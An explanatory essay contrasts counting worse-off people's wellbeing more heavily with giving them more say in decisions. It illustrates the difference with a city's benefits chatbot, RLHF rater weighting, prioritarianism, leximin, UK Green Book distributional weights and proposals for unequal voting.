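# Extra Welfare Weight and Extra Decision Voice for the Worse Off

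## Two ways to favour people who are worse off

Many decisions, such as a city budget or the behaviour of a chatbot used by thousands of people, apply to a whole group. When some members are much worse off than others, whoever designs the decision can favour them in two ways. *Extra welfare weight* means counting a gain in wellbeing for more when it goes to someone worse off. *Extra voice* means giving a person's judgment more influence over the decision than other people's. Extra welfare weight is studied in welfare economics and the theory of distributive justice, while extra voice is studied in democratic theory, and the two literatures have mostly developed separately. Developers of AI systems face both issues, because they train models on many people's ratings and opinions and have to decide, explicitly or by default, how much each person's contribution counts.

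### A city and its benefits assistant

Suppose a city must choose how its AI assistant for welfare benefits will work. Under option X, the assistant still passes claims to human staff, who are slow. Option Y is fast and fully automated. Ana is badly off, lives on benefits and has a complicated case that software tends to get wrong. Ben and Cal are comfortable, use the assistant occasionally and gain from the speed. The figures below represent each person's wellbeing, meaning how well their life goes for them, on a scale that allows comparison between people.

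| | Ana | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X (slow human help) | 16 | 64 | 64 | 144 |
| Option Y (fast, automated) | 1 | 81 | 81 | 163 |

In a move from X to Y, Ana loses 15 points, and Ben and Cal gain 17 each. If the city simply adds up wellbeing, Y is better by 19 points.

The numbers are fictional, but governments face a similar choice. In a survey experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), respondents read about either a benefits system in which trained officials process applications or one in which an AI system checks every document within minutes and detects fraud better than people do. A more pessimistic version, which roughly matches Ana's position under Y, added layoffs, after which the remaining staff could barely review or correct the AI's decisions.

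The city could give Ana's loss extra weight by multiplying each point she loses by some number w, while leaving Ben's and Cal's points unchanged. Her loss then counts as 15w against a combined gain of 34, so the city keeps X if w exceeds 34/15, or about 2.27. Ana's points get the extra weight because her wellbeing is low, and Ben's points would get it if his wellbeing were 16. Prioritarianism, leximin and John Rawls's difference principle are developed versions of this priority for the worse off, and they differ on how far it should go and what it should cover.

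The city could instead give Ana extra votes. If all three people have one vote and choose the option that is better for them, Y wins two to one. If Ana has two votes, the result is a tie, and if she has three, X wins three to two. She might have the extra votes on every decision or only on those that affect her heavily.

The two methods take different inputs. For extra welfare weight, the city needs everyone's wellbeing levels under each option. It enters them into a *social welfare function*, a rule that ranks outcomes based on the wellbeing of the people in them. Nobody has to vote, and the rule covers people who cannot, such as Ana's children. For extra voice, the city needs ballots and a schedule of how many votes each person has. It must know something about people's lives to draw up the schedule, but after that it only counts votes. How much Ana stands to lose makes no further difference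 to the count unless the schedule depends on it.

### Interests and judgments

Ben would be 17 points better off under Y. He may still think that the city should keep X, because a claimant whose file contains a mistake needs a person who can correct it. In that case, without any confusion on his part, his *interest* (what would in fact make his life go better) favours Y and his *judgment* (what he thinks should be done) favours X. The city would count him in favour of Y if it added up interests, but in favour of X if it added up votes.

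In *Social Choice Theory: A Re-examination* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen treated aggregating people's interests and aggregating their judgments as separate exercises. He was criticising Kenneth Arrow's 1951 framework, which founded modern social choice theory, the study of how to combine many individual views or welfares into a collective ranking. Arrow's framework represents each person by a single ranking of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that this ranking depends both on the person's "tastes" in private consumption and on "values" directed at society. So if Ben ranks X above Y, the framework cannot also record that his own life would go better under Y. Gilardone and Baujard (2013), in *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen's idea of justice and democracy*, summarise Sen's 1977 complaint as an objection to using one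 general framework for every social choice problem, and add that he thought Arrow's inadequate for aggregating interests in particular.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) wrote that voting procedures suit elections, referendums and committee decisions but cannot produce an index of social welfare. One problem is that people who do not vote are not counted. Sen gave the example of African Americans, whose interests are inadequately represented in national politics because of lower participation. The second problem remains even if everyone votes, because a vote ranks options without comparing how well off different people are. In the city, Ana ranks X above Y while Ben and Cal rank Y above X. The three ballots would be the same if Ana's wellbeing were 64 under X and 63 under Y. Giving her two more votes changes the result but provides no more information about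 her wellbeing.

Many economists left that information out because, from the 1930s, they accepted Lionel Robbins's view that comparisons of utility between people have no scientific basis. Sen replied that rough comparisons are often enough. For example, nobody needs an exact scale to accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. The city needs somewhat more precision, because Y has the larger total and the answer depends on the sizes of the gains and losses. Even so, if the city counts Ana's points three times, X wins as long as her true loss exceeds 34/3, or about 11.3 points, so X would still win if the estimate of 15 were 3 points too high.

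Relying on measured interests also has a weakness, because a city official had to estimate Ana's 16. Gilardone and Baujard find in Sen's later philosophy the worry that an outside evaluator may substitute his own preferred notion of utility for that of the person he is evaluating. If the official has misunderstood what matters in Ana's life, extra weight on the wrong number does little for her, while a vote lets her state her own conclusion. Gilardone and Baujard also stress Sen's idea that judgments depend on position. An observer on Earth and one in space may compare the sizes of the sun and the moon differently, and neither is merely expressing a taste. Ana likewise judges the benefits office from a position Ben has never been in.

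There is evidence that people in Ben's place guess wrong. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked people in the United States and Britain to choose between a public servant and an AI program that decides benefit claims sooner but wrongly rejects more of them. Answers ran from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some participants answered for themselves, while others predicted the answers of the opposite group, claimants or non-claimants. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 6.4 points in the American sample and by 4.2 points in the British one, although the British participants could earn money for accurate predictions. British claimants' predictions of non-claimants' answers were off by a statistically insignificant 0.9 points. The researchers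 found no credible evidence that non-claimants predicted more accurately if they knew a claimant or had once claimed other benefits.

This is a good reason to ask Ana instead of asking Ben what Ana would want. It does not settle whether the city should treat her answer as a vote or as evidence about her interest, to be used to correct the 16 and the 1 in the table.

### How clicks become a model

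AI developers face that choice on a large scale. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with a language model that can already write answers. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person (a rater) picks the better one. Many thousands of these comparisons make up the *preference data*.

The developer then uses these data to train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes a question and an answer and returns a score. Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula to link scores to clicks. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the probability that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as d increases. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the recorded clicks as closely as possible.

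In the last stage the language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The raters have gone home by now. Whatever influence they have on the finished assistant passes through the scores. (Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly, but the comparisons are the same.)

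Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each compare two styles of answer: X offers a caseworker's reply next week, and Y decides the claim on the spot. Ana clicks X, and Ben and Cal click Y. The best fit gives Y a 2/3 probability of being chosen, which puts its score ln 2, or about 0.69, above X's. This gap would be the same whether Ana stood to lose fifteen points of wellbeing or one, because her click, like her ballot, would be the same in either case. If the developer counts Ana's click three times, X gets three clicks out of five, its score rises to ln 1.5, or about 0.41, above Y's, and training pushes the assistant towards human help.

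Members of the public can also write a model's rules. A developer asks a sample of people to propose principles for the assistant and vote on one another's proposals, then edits those with enough support into a document. A model compares pairs of answers against the document, and its choices replace the raters' clicks. People's input here is closer to a judgment, because the developer asks them how the assistant should behave in general. "Always offer a human" might come from Ben, who would never take up the offer, or from Ana, stating what she needs.

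A click is even more ambiguous. A rater who clicks "this answer is better" may mean that the answer served her better or that the assistant ought to give it. The meaning depends largely on who is clicking. When Ana uses the city's assistant for her own claim and marks a reply as bad, her click is most naturally read as a report of her interest. A paid rater who compares two replies to a stranger's question has no interest at stake, and she is expressing a judgment, often one that follows the developer's written guidelines.

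Neither reading fits well. Ana's click records how a reply struck her at the time, and the mistake in her claim may become apparent only when the money fails to arrive. Gilardone and Baujard reserve the word "judgment" for opinions that rest on careful and reflexive reasoning, and someone who spends ten seconds on two paragraphs of text will rarely reason that way.

The same line of code triples Ana's click whether the click reports an interest or casts a vote, but the tripling should be assessed differently in each case. If her click reports an interest, the multiplier is an attempt at extra welfare weight, and its proper size depends on how badly off she is and how much she stands to lose, neither of which the click records. If her click is a vote, the multiplier is extra voice, and Ben and Cal may ask why they have less say than she does.

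### Three meanings of "worse off"

Ana is worse off in the sense that matters most to theories of welfare, which is that her life as a whole goes badly for her. The 16 and the 1 represent lifetime wellbeing. A medical student who spends one poor year on benefits before a long and prosperous career is not worse off than Ben in this sense.

Governments and developers seldom have data on people's lifetime wellbeing, so they often rely instead on membership of a disadvantaged group, such as benefit claimants, disabled people or an ethnic minority. The student also claims benefits, so a rule that favours claimants favours her as well as Ana.

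Developers have the most data on dissatisfaction with the AI system, which users express through low ratings. But low ratings are an unreliable sign of a hard life. Sen gave the classic reason: people in lasting deprivation may come to terms with it, take pleasure in small things and limit their desires to what seems feasible, while remaining deprived. After years of queues and lost forms, Ana may give the automated assistant four stars out of five. Ben, who expects good service, gives it two because it misread his question about a childcare credit. A developer who tries to help the least satisfied user will then help Ben rather than Ana.

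Group membership and dissatisfaction are somewhat related. Dong and colleagues found claimants less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points in the American sample and 5.7 in the British one. These gaps are modest. When the AI and the public servant performed equally well, the British answers had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, so the two groups must overlap heavily, and whether someone claims benefits is a poor guide to their attitude. The gap still matters for a system that follows the average. Claimants made up 21 per cent of the Americans who answered for themselves, so the overall average was only about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points from the claimants'. The study measured preferences between AI and human decisions, not how well anyone's life was going.

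A city that wants to give out extra votes needs a test that it can apply in public and defend to those who fail it. Of the three meanings, only group membership comes close to providing one, but that test will miss people. Dong and colleagues point out that a badly tuned system can deter people who need benefits from applying, because they fear being falsely accused of fraud. Some residents as badly off as Ana would then not appear on the list of claimants.

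## Giving more weight to the wellbeing of the worse off

The city still has to choose w, the number by which it multiplies Ana's loss. In theories of priority for the worse off, a general rule determines this weight, so nobody has to set it separately for each person.

### Prioritarianism

The philosopher Derek Parfit began *Equality or Priority?* (1995) with an example from Thomas Nagel. A father can move his family to the city, where his disabled child would get medical care, or to the suburbs, where his healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburbs than the disabled child would from the city. A utilitarian aims for the greatest sum of benefits and so chooses the suburbs. Egalitarians, Parfit wrote, also care how well off the people who benefit are, and will sometimes accept a smaller sum for a better distribution.

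He then pointed out that people defend this choice with two different ideas, equality between people and priority for the worse off. Arneson (2014) describes priority as the view that how one person's wellbeing compares with another's does not matter at all, and that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient would be without it. The two ideas disagree if an accident under option X lowers Ben and Cal from 64 to 16 and leaves Ana at 16. Someone who values equality in itself must accept that the accident made things better in one respect, since all three are now equal. A prioritarian would say it made things better in no respect, because two people lost a great deal and nobody gained.

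To rank outcomes, a prioritarian applies a function f to each person's wellbeing and adds up the results:

f(Ana's wellbeing) + f(Ben's wellbeing) + f(Cal's wellbeing)

The function must be increasing, so that every gain counts, and strictly concave, so that each further point adds less than the one before. The square root meets both conditions and gives round numbers in the city's case. The table also shows leximin, which ranks options first by their worst-off position.

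| Rule | Option X | Option Y | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of wellbeing | 16 + 64 + 64 = 144 | 1 + 81 + 81 = 163 | Y |
| Sum of square roots | 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 | 1 + 9 + 9 = 19 | X |
| Leximin | lowest level 16 | lowest level 1 | X |

With square roots, Ana's 15-point loss counts for 3 units and each 17-point gain counts for 1. Per point, her loss weighs 3.4 times as much as Ben's gain, well above the 2.27 at which the city would be indifferent.

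Prioritarianism is compatible with different concave functions, and the choice of function can change the verdict. Suppose the city raises each wellbeing level to a power between 0 and 1 and adds the results. (A power of 0.5 is the square root, and a power of 1 gives the plain sum.) X ranks higher for powers below about 0.66, and Y ranks higher for powers above it. So two prioritarians can agree on every fact about Ana, Ben and Cal and still disagree about the benefits office.

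The weight attaches to a level of wellbeing, not to a person, so the two sums would still be 20 and 19 if Ana and Ben swapped lives. Welfare economists call this condition *anonymity*, meaning that the ranking stays the same when people swap positions. Ana's wellbeing also gets less weight as her life improves. If she had 25 points under X and 10 under Y, she would still lose 15 in the move from X to Y, but the sums would be 21 for X and about 21.2 for Y, so the city would automate.

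### Leximin and the difference principle

Leximin chooses the option with the higher level at the worst-off position. If those levels tie, it compares the second worst-off position, then the third, and so on. In the city's case, it chooses X because the worst-off position is at 16 under X and at 1 under the alternative.

Leximin and the sum of square roots agree about three people, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose that the city has more residents like Ben and Cal, each of whom gains 17 points from Y. With three such residents, counting Ben and Cal, the sums of square roots tie at 28. With four, Y has the higher sum, 37 to 36. Leximin favors X however many such residents there are. Prioritarians, unlike defenders of leximin, accept that enough moderate gains to comfortable people can outweigh a disaster for one person. A more sharply curved f raises the number of comfortable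 people needed, but with any fixed f and gains of this size, some number will be enough.

Rawls's difference principle, which people often mention alongside leximin, applies to *primary goods* rather than wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that the principle covers income, wealth, and powers and positions of office and responsibility. A society satisfies it by adopting the economic system that makes the least advantaged class better off than any other feasible system would, while maintaining equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. The principle compares economic systems and the prospects of social classes. It does not rank two settings of a benefits assistant by the wellbeing of three residents, so it does not directly settle the choice between X and Y. A wealthy man with a miserable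 life would get priority under prioritarianism or leximin because his wellbeing is low, but he does not belong to Rawls's least advantaged class.

Much also depends on where that class ends. *Who are the least advantaged?* shows that under some plausible conditions on the definition, the difference principle can hardly depart from leximin. It can depart further, and add up benefits within the class as Rawls intended, if the class includes everyone below a cutoff some way above the lowest level. Suppose the cutoff is twice the lowest income, and three groups of equal size have incomes of 10, 15 and 60 under one economic system and 9, 17 and 60 under another. The two poorest groups fall below the cutoff in both systems, and their incomes add up to 25 in the first and 26 in the second. This version of the difference principle therefore favours the second system, while leximin favours the first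 because its poorest group has 10 rather than 9.

### The "veto" and the "dictator"

Giving more weight to the wellbeing of the worse off does not give them power over decisions, though a well-known phrase from Rawls makes it sound as if it does. He spoke of those who gain least as having a kind of veto, but they have it only in his thought experiment, in which people agree on principles for their society without knowing what position they will hold in it. They start from equal shares, so any inequality needs everyone's consent, including that of whoever will gain least from it. In a society that follows the difference principle, an unskilled worker, for example, has no right to strike down a tax law.

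Someone with a real veto can also decline to use it. Suppose Ana reads about both options and asks the city for Y because she thinks faster decisions for everybody matter more than her own convenience. Leximin still ranks X first, since her wellbeing would be 16 under X and 1 under Y whatever she asks for.

The second phrase comes from social choice theory. A dictator in Arrow's sense is a person whose preferences always become the group's ranking, whatever everyone else prefers. In a *positional dictatorship*, a rank in the distribution has this role. Leximin is an example, because the lowest levels alone settle the ranking whenever they differ. These rules matter to theorists because, under a few further conditions such as anonymity, rules in which a single rank dominates are the only ones left if officials can compare people's wellbeing levels but not the sizes of gains and losses. Nobody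 can then weigh Ana's 15 against Ben's 17.

However, different people can occupy the same rank under different options. Suppose option Z gives Ana 60, Ben 10 and Cal 90. Leximin ranks X above Z because the worst-off person has 16 under X (Ana) and only 10 under Z (Ben). But Ana would be 44 points better off under Z, so if she were a dictator in Arrow's sense, the city would adopt Z.

### Weights in cost-benefit analysis

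Governments already use extra weight for poorer people in cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's effects in money. An unweighted analysis counts a pound as a pound whoever receives it. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising spending and regulation, lets analysts multiply gains and losses by a *distributional weight*. After adjusting incomes for household size and composition, they calculate

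weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

For a group on half the national median income, the weight is 2^1.3, or about 2.46. For a group on twice the median, it is about 0.41. If a bus scheme brings £1 million to households on half the median and costs households on the median £1.5 million, it has a net loss of £500,000 in the unweighted analysis and a net gain of about £960,000 in the weighted one. Analysts who use the weights must present both results, so that decision makers can see the effect.

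The formula doesn't use anyone's opinion, so an analyst can apply it without consulting bus passengers. Passengers whose pounds are weighted by 2.46 gain no extra influence over the minister. If their incomes rise to the national median, their weight falls to 1.

The formula may not give *extra* weight to the wellbeing of the worse off. HM Treasury describes the 1.3 as an estimate of the elasticity of marginal utility of income, meaning how quickly an additional pound loses value to a person as their income rises. On this description, the weights convert pounds into wellbeing, so a utilitarian who simply adds up everyone's wellbeing would use them too. A prioritarian would add further weight for the worse off.

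Freeman and Groom's independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) calls the same 1.3 an "inequality aversion parameter" and distinguishes it from the elasticity of marginal utility of consumption, which the Treasury had set at 1 for comparing present and future benefits. If 1 is the right figure for how fast the value of an extra pound falls as income rises, a pound gives someone on half the median income twice as much wellbeing as someone on the median. The rest of the 2.46 weight, a factor of about 1.23, would then be extra welfare weight in the prioritarian sense. This is only one way to read the two numbers, and the Green Book does not split the weight like this. Freeman and Groom recommend using 1.25 for both parameters for simplicity, which would remove the gap between them and lower the weight at half the median to about 2.38. They consider anything from 1 to 1.5 plausible,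 so the weight could reasonably lie between 2 and about 2.83. HM Treasury's summary of its October 2026 update to the Green Book's approach to discounting does not mention the welfare weights.

Applying the weights is harder than calculating them. *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026), a study for the Department for Transport, reviews the department's method and considers how benefits in one market pass into others. For example, if a new train line raises rents, some of the gain to low-income passengers passes to their landlords, and an analyst who credits it all to the passengers gives part of it the wrong weight.

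In the United States, similar weights lasted a little over a year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations, issued a new version of its guidance, Circular A-4, in November 2023. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) explains that the new version let agencies use weights based on the marginal utility of income. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it applied to proposed rules from March 2024. An executive order published in February 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) required OMB's director to revoke the 2023 circular and restore the 2003 version. The order's stated purposes were prudent financial management and less regulation, and it did not discuss the weights.

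Economists had objected to them on other grounds. Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance*, a peer review of the draft, argued that agencies should base their primary estimates on conventional market values and report effects on particular groups alongside them. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not…* argues that OMB's function is not society's own. It criticises the assumption that everyone has the same utility function, and warns that weighting property losses by income could be very inefficient. For example, weighting would make a flood barrier that protects expensive houses look much less worthwhile than the homeowners' unweighted losses suggest.

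### Objections and replies

Critics usually object that leximin ignores how much other people lose. Suppose a fourth option raises Ana from 16 to 17 and lowers Ben and Cal from 64 to 18 each. Leximin ranks it above X, although Ana gains one point and the other two lose 92 between them. A defender can reply that nobody under this option is as badly off as Ana is under X. That reply would have some force if a life at 16 were agony and a life at 17 were bearable, but a one-point gain means only that her life is slightly better. Defenders of the difference principle can reply more convincingly that their principle is for choosing economic systems, and that a system that ruins most people for a tiny gain to the poorest is unlikely to be feasible. This does not help leximin as a rule for individual decisions, where such lopsided trade-offs are common.

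Prioritarianism avoids this result. The sum of square roots falls from 20 to about 12.6, so X stays ahead. But prioritarianism has trouble with risk. Suppose a decision affects only Ana, who can have either 37 points for certain or an even chance of 16 or 64. The gamble gives her 40 points on average. A prioritarian who averages square roots gets 6 for the gamble and about 6.08 for the certain option, and so rejects the better bet on her behalf, even though no one else is affected. McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, argues that a proper definition of prioritarianism has to involve risk. He defends the idea that it matters more to benefit people who are worse off, but concludes that the prioritarian view fails. A prioritarian can answer that the risk of leaving someone at 16 matters more than an equal chance of raising someone to 64. This answer is consistent, but it means denying Ana a gamble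 that is good for her.

All of these rules also require comparisons of wellbeing between people. Sen's point that rough comparisons are often enough helps some rules more than others. Leximin requires only knowing which positions are higher and which are lower, while the plain sum requires the sizes of gains and losses. A prioritarian sum requires those sizes and a meaningful zero, because its weights depend on how far above zero each person is. If officials add 20 points to every figure in the city's table, all the gains and losses stay the same, and so do the rankings under the plain sum and leximin. But the sum of square roots becomes about 24.3 for X and 24.7 for Y, which reverses the prioritarian ranking. Officials who use a prioritarian sum therefore have to specify what a life at zero is like, a hard question with no agreed answer.

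The Green Book avoids this problem by using income, which has an obvious zero and good statistics. But two households with the same adjusted income then get the same weight, even if one of them includes someone in constant pain. For wellbeing itself, the most an official can honestly do is try several scales and functions and check whether the answer stays the same. In Ana's case it changes, and the official should report that.

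Sen's worry that outside evaluators may impose their own idea of a person's good also applies here. Business groups and others raised a version of it against the 2023 circular, which allowed agencies to depart from what people are willing to pay if there was evidence of *behavioural biases*, such as a tendency to undervalue a product's benefits. One group of commenters called this a "paternalistic vision of the state" at odds with self-government. Others pointed out that regulators have biases too, and OMB agreed. It asked for high-quality evidence of a bias in the specific regulatory context, and said that agencies could count any loss of autonomy for which there was evidence. These safeguards raise the standard of evidence, but the agency still decides whether its own evidence meets it.

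The objection applies to any rule that uses measured wellbeing, including the plain sum. Extra weight makes it more serious, because the verdict depends heavily on the figures for the worst off. If the official puts Ana's wellbeing under Y at 1 when it is really 4, the correct sum of square roots for Y is 20 rather than 19, and X's lead disappears. The same 3-point mistake about Ben would change the sum by less than 0.2. Officials are also likely to know least about people in Ana's position, if they misjudge claimants as the non-claimants in Dong and colleagues' study did.

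The city can reduce such mistakes by asking Ana, but if it treats her answer as evidence rather than as a vote, the city still decides what to write down.

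## Giving the worse off more say in decisions

If the city counts Ana's answer as a vote, no official has to translate it into a wellbeing figure. Her vote for X counts whatever her reasons. But she is one voter among many, and most of the others are comfortable. Several philosophers have therefore considered giving people in her position more than an equal say. Their schemes grant the extra influence on different grounds, which determine who gets it, on which questions, and when they lose it.

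### What the extra voice attaches to

Under *stake-weighted voting*, a person's vote counts more on a decision the larger her *stake* in it, meaning how much the decision affects her interests. Ana would have a heavy vote on the benefits assistant and a light one on a new roof for the opera house. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that weighting votes by stakes serves self-government and welfare better than equal votes do. Turner notes in *What justifies electoral voice?* that a stake can also work as a threshold, so that everyone with some interest in a decision gets exactly one vote.

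Stake-weighting does not favour the worse off as such. For example, the owner of forty rented houses may have more at stake in a rent cap than any of his tenants. In the city, Ana stands to lose 15 points, while Ben and Cal stand to gain 17 each, so votes in proportion to those figures would give her 15 out of 49, slightly less than an equal share. She would get more than an equal share only if a decision affected her more than it affected other people, or if the city gave her points extra weight when measuring stakes.

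*Fixed extra votes* stay with a person across all decisions. If Ana has three votes, she can cast all three on the opera house roof as well as on the benefits assistant. This is cruder than stake-weighting but much easier to run. The city has to confirm that she qualifies and check occasionally that she still does. Under stake-weighting, it would need a new estimate of everyone's stakes before each ballot, and voters would have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

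Reserved seats and vetoes are given to a group. Mráz (2021) sorts electoral quotas by the stage of an election they apply to. *Output quotas* set aside a minimum share of seats in an assembly, such as 30 per cent for women. *Procedural quotas* require parties to put a minimum share of candidates from the group on their lists. *Input quotas* apply inside the parties, for example to their leadership. Under any of these, Ana still casts one vote. The quota changes who can stand or sit in the assembly, so any extra influence she gains comes through other claimants. If most of them have simple claims that the software handles well, their representatives may support Y.

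The political theorist Iris Marion Young went further in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), proposing that oppressed groups should have a veto over policies that affect them directly, such as reproductive rights policy for women. A claimants' assembly with this power could stop the city from adopting Y even if every other resident wanted it. But a veto only blocks change, so if the city had already automated the benefits office, the claimants could not use it to bring the human staff back.

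### Mill's extra votes for the educated

The best-known defence of unequal votes, John Stuart Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), would have favoured people like Ben. Mill argued that women and the working class should have the vote, and that better-educated people should have several votes each. He based the extra votes on competence, and Turner finds three arguments for them. Mill feared that working-class voters, once they were the majority, would threaten the property of the better off and damage the whole economy. He thought extra votes for educated people would teach society to value intellectual excellence. Above all, he thought educated people were more likely to be right about the common good, which he believed everyone should vote for.

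Mill also wanted to deny the vote to people who could not read or do arithmetic, who paid no tax, or who lived on parish relief, which was local aid for the poor. Ana would therefore have had no vote. Turner traces the exclusion of people on relief to Mill's assumption that they were responsible for their own circumstances.

Yet Mill called it a "personal injustice" to deny other people a vote, even those whose political opinions he thought worth little. This is hard to explain if votes exist to produce good policies, because an ignorant voter may make the policies worse. Turner remarks that if he emailed the manager of Manchester United with advice on team selection, he should not be surprised if the manager ignored it. Turner's solution is that a vote has two purposes in Mill's theory. The first is to influence policy, and competence matters for that. The second is to make legislators aware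 of a person's interests and of how things look from her position, which she knows best whatever her education. Competent people should therefore have more votes, but everyone needs at least one to be heard.

This explains why Ana should have a vote but not why she should have three. Once legislators know what dealing with the benefits office is like for her, they learn nothing more from her second and third votes. Giving her extra votes requires a reason for her view to weigh more, unless legislators tend to ignore people who have only one vote.

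### One extra vote for the worst-off person

Bengtson (2022), in *One person, one vote and the importance of baseline*, imagines a democracy in which everyone has one vote except the worst-off person, who has two, perhaps as compensation for being worst off. He uses this thought experiment to test how good the reasons for insisting on one person, one vote are, not to propose a reform. Most of those reasons easily justify rejecting a monarchy, in which the king decides alone. Bengtson asks whether they would also require a community that already had the extra vote to abolish it, and concludes that they would not.

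One of these reasons is that people need votes to protect their interests. Under Bengtson's scheme, everybody still has a vote. In a city of 100,000 voters, Ana's extra vote would reduce every other voter's share of the total by about a thousandth of one per cent, and a single vote has almost no chance of deciding an election. Ben could object that he has a worse opportunity to protect his interests than Ana has. Bengtson replies that Ana's opportunity may have been worse than Ben's to begin with, in which case abolishing her extra vote could make their opportunities more unequal.

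Bengtson treats self-government similarly. It means having control over one's own life, and a vote mostly gives a person a very small share of control over other people's lives. A neighbour's second vote makes no relevant difference to how much control Ben has over his own life. On welfare, Bengtson says nobody has the evidence to compare the two systems in general, but he finds it hard to believe that an extra vote for the poorest person would never do at least as well as equal votes.

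These replies depend heavily on the extra vote being tiny, but a tiny extra vote does very little for Ana. A scheme large enough to help her would also mean a larger loss for Ben. If each of the poorest 10,000 residents had an extra vote, their share of the total would rise from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent, and every other voter's share would fall by about 9 per cent. Bengtson's point about unequal starting positions might still justify the change, but the loss to other voters would not be negligible.

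### Guerrero's power inversion democracy

In *Power Inversion Democracy*, Guerrero defends a far larger departure from equal votes as a serious option for reform. He starts from the power that people have outside the polling booth. Some can fund campaigns and lobbyists (economic power), some can influence others through their position or social skill (social power), and some affect what the public believes and whom it trusts as a source of knowledge (epistemic power). Ana and Rupert Murdoch would each have one vote in the same election but unequal power over what the government does.

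Guerrero would give every citizen a *power score* that combines these kinds of power, and give stronger votes to people with lower scores. A detailed score might include income, assets, debts, months of unemployment, years of education, the endowment of the person's university, social media followers, and positions held in churches, parties and the media. A rough one might use a few broad categories, for example whether someone earns more than $50,000, $500,000 or $5 million, and whether they have a degree. The detailed score would be more accurate but would cost more and intrude more on privacy. Guerrero leaves the inputs and their weights to research on who influences politics. He adds that the score might end up relying on the income and wealth people already report to tax authorities.

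To show how the votes would work, he imagines a country with 100 million voters. Officials rank them by power and divide them into 100 groups of one million. The most powerful group has a score of 100 and the least powerful a score of 1. A person's vote strength is 101 minus their group's score.

| Group of one million voters | Power score | Strength of each vote |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful | 100 | 1 |
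| Next most powerful | 99 | 2 |
| Near the middle | 50 | 51 |
| Second least powerful | 2 | 99 |
| Least powerful | 1 | 100 |

The least powerful million people have a combined voting strength of 100 million, about the same as the most powerful 13.6 million people. The top 13 million have 91 million between them (1 + 2 + … + 13 = 91), and about 640,000 people from the next group, whose votes have a strength of 14 each, supply the other 9 million. (Guerrero's own figure is 14.1 million, and he lists a strength of 50 for the group near the middle, but the numbers used here follow from his rule.) The total strength of all votes is 5,050 million. The least powerful 30 per cent of voters hold just over half of it, so they would defeat the other 70 per cent if they all voted the same way.

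That would be a drastic change, though Guerrero points out that existing democracies tolerate large inequalities between votes. California has about 62 times as many people as Vermont, but each state elects two US senators, so a Vermonter has about 62 times as much say over the Senate as a Californian. The usual justification is that distinct political communities deserve equal representation. Guerrero groups his proposal with this and other accepted departures from one person, one vote.

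In the city, the result would depend on the three residents' positions in the ranking. Suppose Ana has a power score of 10, Ben 50 and Cal 55. Their votes have strengths of 91, 51 and 46, so Ben and Cal outvote her by 97 to 91. If Ben's score is 60 and Cal's is 70, their combined strength falls to 72, so Ana outvotes them and X wins. The benefits assistant and Ana's loss under Y are the same in both cases.

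The score also measures power, which is only loosely connected to wellbeing, so the wealthy man with a miserable life would have a weak vote even though prioritarianism gives him priority. But a detailed score would distinguish Ana from the medical student on benefits better than a list of benefit claimants would, because it would include the student's education.

Even in a society where everyone had nearly the same power, sorting people into hundredths would give those in the top group votes a hundred times weaker than those of people barely less powerful. Guerrero says that the scores should respond to how much inequality there is, and that his system should come close to one person, one vote in a roughly equal society. A ranking into hundredths cannot achieve this because it records only people's order, not the size of the gaps between them. A workable version would need to base vote strength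 on those gaps.

### Reasons for extra voice

Guerrero's most practical argument is that extra votes would protect the interests of people whom politicians now neglect. He argues that when everyone has an equal vote, politicians care more about the support of a few rich or influential people because it brings them many other votes. Those people can buy healthcare, education and security for themselves and need government least. If the least powerful had the strongest votes, candidates would have to learn about their problems and deliver improvements. Guerrero expects the results to be better in both utilitarian and prioritarian terms, since public help does most for those in greatest need. He also suggests that most people would choose power inversion if they did not know what their position in society would be.

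This case for extra votes depends on results, so it would fail if Ana's stronger vote never protected anything she cared about. A lack of material gains would weaken the case but not quite refute it, because some of what she cares about isn't material, such as being able to speak to a person about her claim.

Guerrero also argues that equal political power matters in itself, because without it some people rule over others. On this view, a stronger vote for Ana offsets the influence Ben gets from his money and contacts, and it would be justified even if she used it to support a war memorial that did nothing for her income. Mráz defends electoral quotas on similar grounds. He thinks they are justified because they equalise people's opportunities for political influence, not because they lead to better policies or compensate for the past, and only for as long as equal opportunity requires them.

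This reason for extra voice depends less than the others on whether the worse off gain materially, but it still depends partly on results. If poor people had votes a hundred times stronger than rich people's for several decades and their lives did not improve, they might have wanted other things. Alternatively, rich people might have kept control by persuading poor voters or pressuring the politicians they elected, in which case the scheme would not have equalised power.

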